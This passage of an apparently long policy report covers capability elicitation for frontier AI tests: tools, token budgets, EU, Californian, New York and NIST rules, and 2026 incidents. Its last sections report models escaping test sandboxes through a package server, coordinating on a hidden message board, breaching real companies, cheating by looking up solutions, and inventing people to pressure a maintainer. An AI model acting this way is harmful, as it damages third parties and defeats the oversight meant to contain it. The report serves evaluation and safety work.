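- On the 33 cloning questions, Python had no clear effect, and Sonnet remained well below the experts.

The difference makes sense given what the questions involve. Some sequence questions ask how many pieces an enzyme would cut a stretch of DNA into, or how long each piece would be. A text-only model has to keep track of hundreds of letters, while a short program can count them exactly. Cloning questions involve a plan with several steps, and simulating a step with a software package doesn't identify the right plan.

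Without Python, Sonnet scored below the experts on every set except one about reading tables. A tester who tested it only without Python would have concluded that the model was worse than an expert at handling sequences, although anyone could have reversed that result with free software. The institutes noted that real users often have similar tools, so tests that include these tools measure the risk more accurately.

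The cloning result is less certain because the set had only 33 questions. If a model answers about half of them correctly, the standard error is around nine percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate gain.

In the o1 test, US AISI and UK AISI found much the same pattern. Python brought o1 close to the experts on the sequence questions but helped only marginally with cloning. The US institute then asked o1 each cloning question 20 times, with Python available, and kept the most frequent answer. With both the tool and the repeated attempts, o1 matched the experts. The institute did not repeat the exercise for the 600 sequence questions because it would have cost too much, so nobody knows whether o1 would have overtaken the experts there.

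The question format also affected the results. The US institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and its scores generally fell. But many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 when the answer key had 379. An error that small would probably not matter to a researcher planning an experiment.

Neither test gave the models many ways to look things up. The institute expected its Python packages not to help with questions about laboratory protocols, so it ran those questions without tools. That was reasonable for these packages, but searching the scientific literature might well have helped. LAB-Bench also has sets of questions about databases, published papers and supplementary material. The institute left these out of its main tests and ran them only when repeating the benchmark's original set-up, without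 tools. It called its own tools "fairly basic" and expected web search, literature access and tools made for the task to raise scores further.

The results show that a small, free toolkit can change how a model compares with experts, but they do not establish the most a well-equipped biologist could get from either model. The US institute said it was uncertain how the scores translated into real-world risk. The UK institute ran separate biology tests but did not publish the findings.

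The set of tools a threat actor can use may also grow. In October 2026, UK AISI reported testing whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can do that, testers can no longer exclude a tool just because its makers restrict access to it.

### The limits of the 2024 results

Both reports warn that the scores may understate the models' abilities. The institutes had little time, tried only one basic kind of agent and spent significantly less on each task than a human worker would have cost. METR's protocol, published earlier that year, called for spending at least twice the human cost. The error bars in the o1 report cover variation between tasks but, according to the institutes, not how results might change with another agent design.

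The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but thought a version better adapted to tools might score higher. On a UK task that required agents to work with possibly faulty tools, the released preview of o1 succeeded in 73% of attempts and the early version of o1 in 24%. Trouble calling tools is a likely cause of the lower score, which would make it a poor measure of the model's reasoning. The UK institute wrote that it was "not able" to assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities.

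In the Sonnet test, the institutes adapted their agents mainly to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to avoid underestimating how far the new model might exceed its rivals on potentially harmful tasks. This also made the rival models' scores weaker evidence of what those models could not do.

The UK institute's hacking tests produced some better evidence of inability. After Sonnet failed three tasks on its own, a human tester gave it hints or corrected its course, but it still completed none of them. On one task, it could not write a working exploit even after the tester supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code. Three tasks are too few to support a general claim, but each failure is more convincing than an unaided one because many attackers could not have supplied the same help.

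### The 2025 protocol for elicitation

By 2025, teams within the UK institute were using methods that varied and often did not carry over from one model or task to another. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising them. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes the resulting checklist. In the order that a team would probably use them, its main steps are:

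1. Establish a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs, and run a small pilot.
3. Keep the answers out of the material used to improve the agent, and allow for differences between the development tasks and the test tasks.
4. Look for egregious failures and fix them.
5. Make sure the agent uses outside tools appropriately.
6. Exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, including chain-of-thought reasoning.
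7. Record the results in a standard format, including attempts that did not work.

To find out whether a sequence package helps a model with biology, for example, a team would first measure the model without the package, then try both set-ups on a few development questions. If the agent kept sending the package badly formatted input, the team would fix that before the main test. It would also report any prompt changes that failed to help, so that colleagues didn't repeat them.

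The UK institute's protocol has much in common with METR's from 2024, especially in repairing obvious faults and separating development from testing. METR specified a minimum set of tools and a rule for stopping, whereas the UK institute lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access as example tools and leaves the choice to researchers. It describes some of the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

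The institute also wanted experiments to represent threat actors with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice might take the first answer from a chat window, while a well-funded group might run several copies of the model that critique one another's work. Testing both would show which actors could reach a given level of performance, and would suit an inability claim that specifies a threat actor.

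A score alone can't show whether the team has done enough engineering. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of the UK institute's practice, points out that a pass rate doesn't show how many more tasks a model would solve after further engineering, or how much work that would take. The institute therefore increasingly reads transcripts of the agents' work alongside their scores.

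### Cyber ranges and larger budgets

In early 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long sequence of attacks. Most of its earlier hacking tests were puzzles that tested one or two skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then showed a significant improvement on these longer simulations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish.

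Success on a range depends heavily on how many tokens the model may use. UK AISI estimates that one range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its mid-2026 paper *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The institute's standard hacking tests had previously stopped at 2.5 million. At that limit, every model would have failed the range, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

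The institute ran other tests at a series of budgets to see how scores changed.

| Test | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK hacking puzzles | To 10 million tokens or more | Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only at these budgets, and some took up to 50 million |
| Software engineering benchmarks | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
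| Hacking time horizon, one recent model | From 2.5 million to 50 million | The horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Hacking time horizon, frontier trend | From 2.5 million to 50 million | The horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| HealthBench, a test of health questions | Within the usual budgets | Every model stopped improving |

The time horizons here use an 80% chance of success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%.

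Extra tokens can help an agent explore and correct its mistakes in one long attempt, or a tester can divide them among several shorter attempts. They help most when the agent can check its work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. This probably explains why they brought no gain on HealthBench. Larger budgets may do less for biology for the same reason, since a bench experiment can take days, but the institute has not established that.

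In the institute's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the smallest token budget that was enough to succeed rose with the time a person would need. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens (an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0). A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a severe attack.

Newer models also gain more than older ones from a larger token budget. Across models released over the previous year, measured hacking ability rose about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends partly on the limit testers set.

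These findings cast doubt on the US institute's 2024 check of its message budget. When the institute cut the Cybench limit from 100 messages to 50, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than one percentage point, so the institute suggested that going above 100 would help only modestly. That was reasonable for Sonnet, but o1, tested a month later with the same limit, kept solving more tasks after the other models had levelled off. Testers therefore have to check each new model to find the point where its scores stop rising.

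UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests. Testers would keep raising a model's token budget until a larger one no longer lets it solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when they stop, the institute treats it as a lower bound. This rule is useful for claims that a model can't do something, because it distinguishes a weak model from a test that ended too soon. However, it covers only one affordance, the token budget. An agent with a poor scaffold might stop improving at 5 million tokens, while the same model with a better scaffold might keep improving up to 50 million.

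Tests with large budgets are expensive, so the institute is also looking for ways to predict their results from runs with smaller budgets. It doesn't yet know how reliable such predictions are. On the public software benchmark TerminalBench, performance was still rising at ten times the budget typical of published tests.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

After the US institute became CAISI in June 2025, it published several evaluations of Chinese models. These models were already public, and the evaluations were mainly meant to compare them with American ones.

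In autumn 2025, CAISI found that the best American model it tested beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had made V4 look competitive with those models, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test called PortBench.

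CAISI used Inspect's ReAct agent for the V4 tests, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and a set of hacking tasks, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The weighting probably reflects price differences between kinds of token. CAISI appears to have used the same general-purpose agent for every model.

The centre knew that this lowered some scores. In a note to its results, reproduced in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, it says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. The UK institute's scores on other software benchmarks rose by about 25% as the budget increased from 1 million tokens, so the shortfall could be substantial.

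In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking puzzles and on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. Later that month, CAISI worked with the UK institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models in hacking. For that comparison, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models, because a blocked request would have counted as a failure whether or not the model could do the task.

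In mid-2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, but it tested a wider range of abilities and may have used different agents and budgets, so the two estimates need not conflict.

Tools can also distort a comparison by giving agents a way to cheat. When CAISI searched its records of Cybench tests, it found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online three times and OpenAI's o3 had done so once. It found no cases among the other models it checked. Removing internet access would make the scores fairer, but it would also take away a tool that a real attacker has. Testers can keep the tool and discount false successes by checking the transcripts, as CAISI did with software built for the purpose. UK AISI has since found cheating in all of its cyber capability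 evaluations.

### Why equal treatment doesn't establish inability

Giving every model the same agent and budget is a sensible way to compare them. If DeepSeek's model had a basic agent and engineers had spent a month improving its American rival's, nobody could tell how much of the gap in their scores came from the engineers' work. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models.

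An inability claim concerns one model and asks for its best performance with anything the threat actor could supply. A common agent may be far from the best one for every model in the test. Suppose that 60% on a hacking test indicates a dangerous level of ability, and that two models get these scores:

| | Common agent | Best agent for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 45% | 72% |
| Model Y | 55% | 65% |

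Both models appear to be below the dangerous level when tested with the common agent, but are above it with the agents that suit them best. Their ranking also changes, so the comparison between them holds only for the agents used in the test. METR's preliminary results with ReAct and Triframe also suggested that the best agent varies by model.

A comparison estimates the difference between two models' success rates with one set of affordances, A_test. Even a precise estimate of that difference doesn't put an upper limit on either model's success rate across A_threat.

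Equal token budgets are also a problem when models' prices differ. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it considered most competitive on cost. According to Digital Watch, DeepSeek's model was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could give DeepSeek's model more attempts on many tasks. Testers assessing a threat might do better to base budgets on the attacker's money than on tokens.

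Models with downloadable weights need the most additional work because anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune them. A_threat therefore includes versions that the developer never released. An inability claim has to cover those versions, although a comparison of the original models can reasonably leave them out. Token budgets also call for caution, because the UK institute found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. A small common budget can make the strongest model look weaker than it is and closer to its rivals.

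### What the institutes publish and what they claim for it

Most government test results have not been public. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the institute had tested over 30 models and had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The institute keeps some findings private because they contain sensitive material. For example, a complete description of a successful biology test might also show readers how to get dangerous help from the model.

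UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of two years of testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised to show what leading systems "can and cannot currently do". The institute's own account of its methods does not support a word as strong as "cannot". In its later work on budgets, the institute treats a score that is still rising as only a lower bound.

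UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* states that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. The institute presents the results as information to help governments decide whether to intervene, and gives developers feedback on their models. The joint reports on Sonnet and o1 likewise describe their findings as preliminary and partial, and say they should not be treated as a judgement on whether either model was fit for release.

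Less is public about the tools used in US pre-release tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes attacked the system that blocks misuse of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI also describes joint work on safeguards against biological misuse and on the security of its products. These tests check whether someone can get past a restriction, so they provide little evidence about which tools CAISI supplies when it measures capability. By October 2026, CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

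The institutes also haven't agreed on a common standard for testing agents. In July 2026, an international network of government institutes issued guidance on good testing practice (NAAIMES, 2026), but it excludes tests of agents because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and isolation. For agent testing, the guidance refers readers to other work, including METR's example protocol and a guidance document from NIST.

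## What do laws and technical standards require?

A law binds a developer more firmly than its own safety framework, which it can rewrite, as Anthropic did in 2026. The EU has come closest to setting a legal standard for elicitation. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a framework and follow it, while US federal guidance on testing is voluntary.

### The EU's Code of Practice

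The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article gives little detail about what such an evaluation involves.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, details how the EU expects developers to test their models. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest statement so far of those expectations.

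The Act applies to every company that provides such a model in the EU, but the Code binds only those that sign it. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), so it has to show compliance in another way. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

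Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which covers models that create or improve AI systems autonomously. For each risk, the company defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. Placing a model below a tier usually means claiming that it can't do something, so the result depends on how the company tested it.

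### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter deals with elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging. The examples are adapting the computing power used during the test, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, signatories must also:

- match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario
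- match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

The Code's rule on misuse actors comes closer than any of the developers' frameworks to requiring that A_test be at least as enabling as every set in A_threat. Signatories have to match the attacker's resources, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy required only enough resources to extrapolate to a realistic attacker.

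The rule on expected use covers any AI system that the company plans to build the model into, or is considering. It also covers systems that already use similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. A company that intends to sell a coding agent with a command line and a web browser therefore can't rely on a test in a chat window.

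The definitions are also demanding. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which Samwald and colleagues place beyond best practice. Copying the set-up most other developers use would not be enough. "Model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

Appendix 3.4 requires that the test team have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The team must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that would lower the score. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It sets no minimum for tokens or attempts.

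### Where signatories can choose

The Code leaves the choice of tools to the signatory. Under its glossary, items that follow "including" are a minimum, but in Appendix 3.2 scaffolding and tools follow "such as", so they are probably only examples. A signatory could argue that it reached the state of the art through fine-tuning and prompting alone, although it would still have to match the model's expected use.

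Signatories also write their own risk scenarios, so they choose the misuse actors they have to match. The scenarios must be "appropriate", but a company that considers only a lone novice will need far fewer tools than one that considers a criminal group. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Samwald and colleagues describe an attacker more precisely. When companies protect a model against theft by outsiders other than states, they must assume a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. Appendix 3 has no such description of the people who might misuse a model.

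Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and improvements after the test. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin, just as OpenAI doesn't specify the size of its own.

Finally, Appendix 3 doesn't apply to the "lighter-touch" tests that companies run at various points in a model's life. Companies must do a full assessment before release, but the lighter tests help determine whether they do another one later. A misleadingly low score may therefore lead a company to skip that later assessment, a weakness shared by the UK institute's light tier.

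### Could the EU prove a breach?

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission lists powers to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Full enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

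The AI Office should have plenty of evidence about signatories. Before releasing a model, each company must send the office a report that describes how it elicited the model's capabilities and what resources the testers had. The company must also explain under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads these samples might notice that an agent had no browser or kept crashing.

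The AI Office can also test a model itself. *Article 92* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows this when a company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office request the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. With this much access, officials or the experts they appoint could attach their own tools and rerun a hacking test.

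Suppose one company tests a model's hacking ability with a command line, standard security software and 2.5 million tokens, while another adds a public toolkit like Incalmo and allows 50 million tokens. Both teams may be competent, but the first would have trouble defending its setup as state of the art, because published research shows that such toolkits and budgets can greatly change the results. If the only difference were that one team used the ReAct scaffold and the other used Triframe, the AI Office would have a much weaker case against either, since the better scaffold seems to vary by model.

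The clearest breach would be a company leaving a tool out of its test and then releasing a product that includes it. The AI Office would only need to compare the test with the product. A breach would be harder to prove if the AI Office reran a test with a better agent and the score rose from 20% to 70%. That would be strong evidence of under-elicitation, but the company could reply that the agent came out after its own test and that the state of the art was lower at the time of the test. And because the Code is voluntary, the AI Office would have to show that the company had broken the Act.

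Outsiders can also do some checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their tests with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in tests on weapons. A comparison like this can show which techniques a developer reports using, but not whether the developer used them well enough to match an attacker.

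A dispute about tool access would probably begin in private, because the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for when these aren't enough. It also has few staff for this work. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more.

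### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

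California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires each large frontier developer to write, implement and publish its own framework describing, among other things, how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't set a standard for elicitation or specify which tools a model should have in a test.

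The law can still turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, because a developer must implement the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Whether this helps depends on the framework's wording. Suppose one developer promises to test every model with a command line, a browser and a budget of 50 million tokens, while another promises "appropriate" scaffolding. If both skip the browser, the first has plainly broken its promise, but the attorney general would struggle to prove that the second had.

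The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, because they have less to defend in court if they promise less. For example, OpenAI's framework for regulators omits its promise to use the best available scaffolds, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for this.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, including how they would check whether a model could become more dangerous when someone combined it with other software or gave it more computing power. Developers would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. These requirements came close to covering tools, although they didn't specify any.

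Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. It sets no separate standard for elicitation.

### What NIST advises

American testers can use two sets of NIST guidelines, both of which still appear to be drafts. One of them, NIST AI 800-1, covers the risk that people will misuse advanced models. The US AI Safety Institute issued the second draft in January 2025 and, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, took comments until 15 March.

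In this draft, NIST advises developers to "maximize model performance" in tests by adjusting prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning the model or using other means. If a threat actor could put more effort or resources into this than the testers did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results. The principle is right, but NIST doesn't explain how to measure the gap or how large it can be before a failed test stops being useful.

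It offers a more practical remedy for tests of safeguards, where a team of experts tries to get around a model's restrictions. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or dividing a difficult task into easier pieces. The same idea would work in capability tests. For example, a tester who can't give an agent a month to break into a network could start it halfway through the attack.

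An appendix to the draft gives examples of tools for different kinds of test:

- For mathematical questions, the model can have space to reason in writing and the ability to run Python.
- For biological questions, it can have the specialist tools that a person would use in the same work, such as bioinformatics software.
- For tasks on a computer, it can have a command line, programs that run code and a text editor.

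NIST notes that adding tools to a set of questions may better indicate how a model performs in realistic conditions. Its biology advice matches what the US institute did in its late 2024 tests. But NIST offers the tools as examples in a non-exhaustive list, and it also lists questions without tools as a kind of test, so two testers could follow the draft and disagree about whether a model needs a sequence database.

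The other draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NIST aimed it mainly at technical staff who run evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

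*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, drew on the draft for three principles: results should be comparable, tests should reflect real use as far as is practical, and testers should control costs. These principles can conflict. The network advises testers always to grade models in the same way, but allows them to vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also asks them to record each change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Those records would help a reviewer judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to find out what the models can do, whichever tools they chose.

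### What the industry reports doing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, published *Frontier Capability Assessments* in April 2025. It describes members' emerging practices but doesn't commit any member to following them. Its advice on elicitation is mostly about "bottleneck" tests, which check whether a model has a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm. An example is the practical laboratory skill that a novice would need to make a biological weapon.

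The Forum suggests basing the amount of elicitation on what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with the money and techniques available to them. It mentions scaffolding tools, prompting strategies and ways to use more computing power while the model runs. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, a developer may be able to estimate the gains from earlier tests, but a larger jump in ability may call for new experiments.

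The Forum sorts failures much as METR does. It also recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, and either leaving room for better techniques or treating the results as valid for a limited time. These bottleneck tests take a few days to a couple of weeks at first, and longer if the results are worrying. The EU's Code, published three months later, suggests at least 20 business days.

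The table applies two questions to each law or guideline.

| | Status | Would two competent testers choose the same tools? | Could an enforcer prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with a binding law | Often not, though both must match the product's expected tools | In clear cases, such as a missing tool that the product has |
| SB 53 | In force | Only if their frameworks name the tools | Yes, if the developer made a specific promise and broke it |
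| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Only if their frameworks name the tools | Probably much as in California |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft | Not necessarily, since the tools are examples | No, because it is voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First draft | Not necessarily, since the set-up depends on the purpose of the test | No, because it is voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Published description of industry practice | Not necessarily, since each developer judges what an adversary could do | No, because it commits nobody |

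### Why not list the tools?

The main argument for flexible wording is that a fixed list of tools would soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. A list based on the US institute's hacking tests of late 2024 would have left out Incalmo, which appeared the following year. The message limit in those tests would also have given an agent little chance of completing the long attacks that some models can now carry out.

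A list of required tools may not suit every subject, and developers may supply only what is on it. A phrase like "state of the art" avoids both problems and becomes more demanding as the field advances, without a new law. However, a company may not learn whether a regulator agrees with its choice of tools until after the model is on the market.

The EU could keep the flexible wording and still be more specific. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Safety and Security chapter in accordance with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act. The AI Office could therefore publish a dated list of minimum tools for each risk and update it every few months, while companies still had to use the state of the art. A tester who gave a model only a command line when the current list included a network attack toolkit would then find it much harder to claim to have met the standard.

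## Can testers give a model full tool access safely?

A hacking test that met the EU's standard would give the model much of what a real attacker has, including a command line, a network and a target. Each also makes a mistake more harmful. An agent that can scan a simulated network can scan a real one if someone has left a connection open. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during hacking tests.

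Testers usually run these tests with the model's classifiers turned off. Classifiers are programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous activity, so leaving them on could make a capable model look incapable. Without them, safety depends largely on the sandbox (the isolated computing environment where the agent works), but the models that most need a secure sandbox are also the most likely to find a flaw in it.

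### OpenAI's package server

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which agents must exploit software flaws. OpenAI was using it to estimate the most its models could do. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal server that fetched them from outside. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this server, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test.

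The way out was therefore the package server, one of the agents' tools. Removing it would have made the test safer but less realistic, because agents often need extra software.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several other causes. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board on the package server and used it to share discoveries and computing power. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks discussed there (93%), and some of these may have no known solution. One OpenAI team had noticed activity on the board in late May. The leaders who handled an outage of the server in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed after staff rebuilt the server. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the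 security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The breakout also spoiled the test as a measurement. Most of the agents on the message board had already found the right answer by cheating, and they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to check their method too. The attack showed considerable hacking ability but did not raise their scores.

OpenAI has since been moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and adding controls between that work and the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all tests with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls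 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Irregular's tests for four developers

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests that Irregular, an AI security company, had built or was running. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge meant to measure hacking ability. The model was supposed to attack a fictional target without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left a connection open.

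After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts told the models they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an internal research model attacked an unrelated company but stopped when it recognised the target was real.

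In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but it now concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Realistic tests make this mistake easier to make, because a model has fewer clues that it has left the simulation.

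Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself.
- Before the test, the evaluator checks the sandbox's settings, has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
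- The prompt states which systems and actions are off limits.
- A monitor follows the run live, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes out of bounds.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a third-party company during testing. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was tested in a sandbox designed to isolate it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It promised a full account once it had all the facts, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian's *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta decides when to reduce a model's safeguards for a test.

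Google, the last of the four to confirm a case, confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet during one of Irregular's tests. In response, OpenAI promised to review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to the news site CyberScoop.

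A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. That would explain why Anthropic told its models they were offline when they were not. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular defends controlled internet access as "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check each set-up. It has promised to document each test more clearly, do more manual review, and check before each run that fictional names don't match real ones.

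### UK AISI left the internet on deliberately

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

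In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

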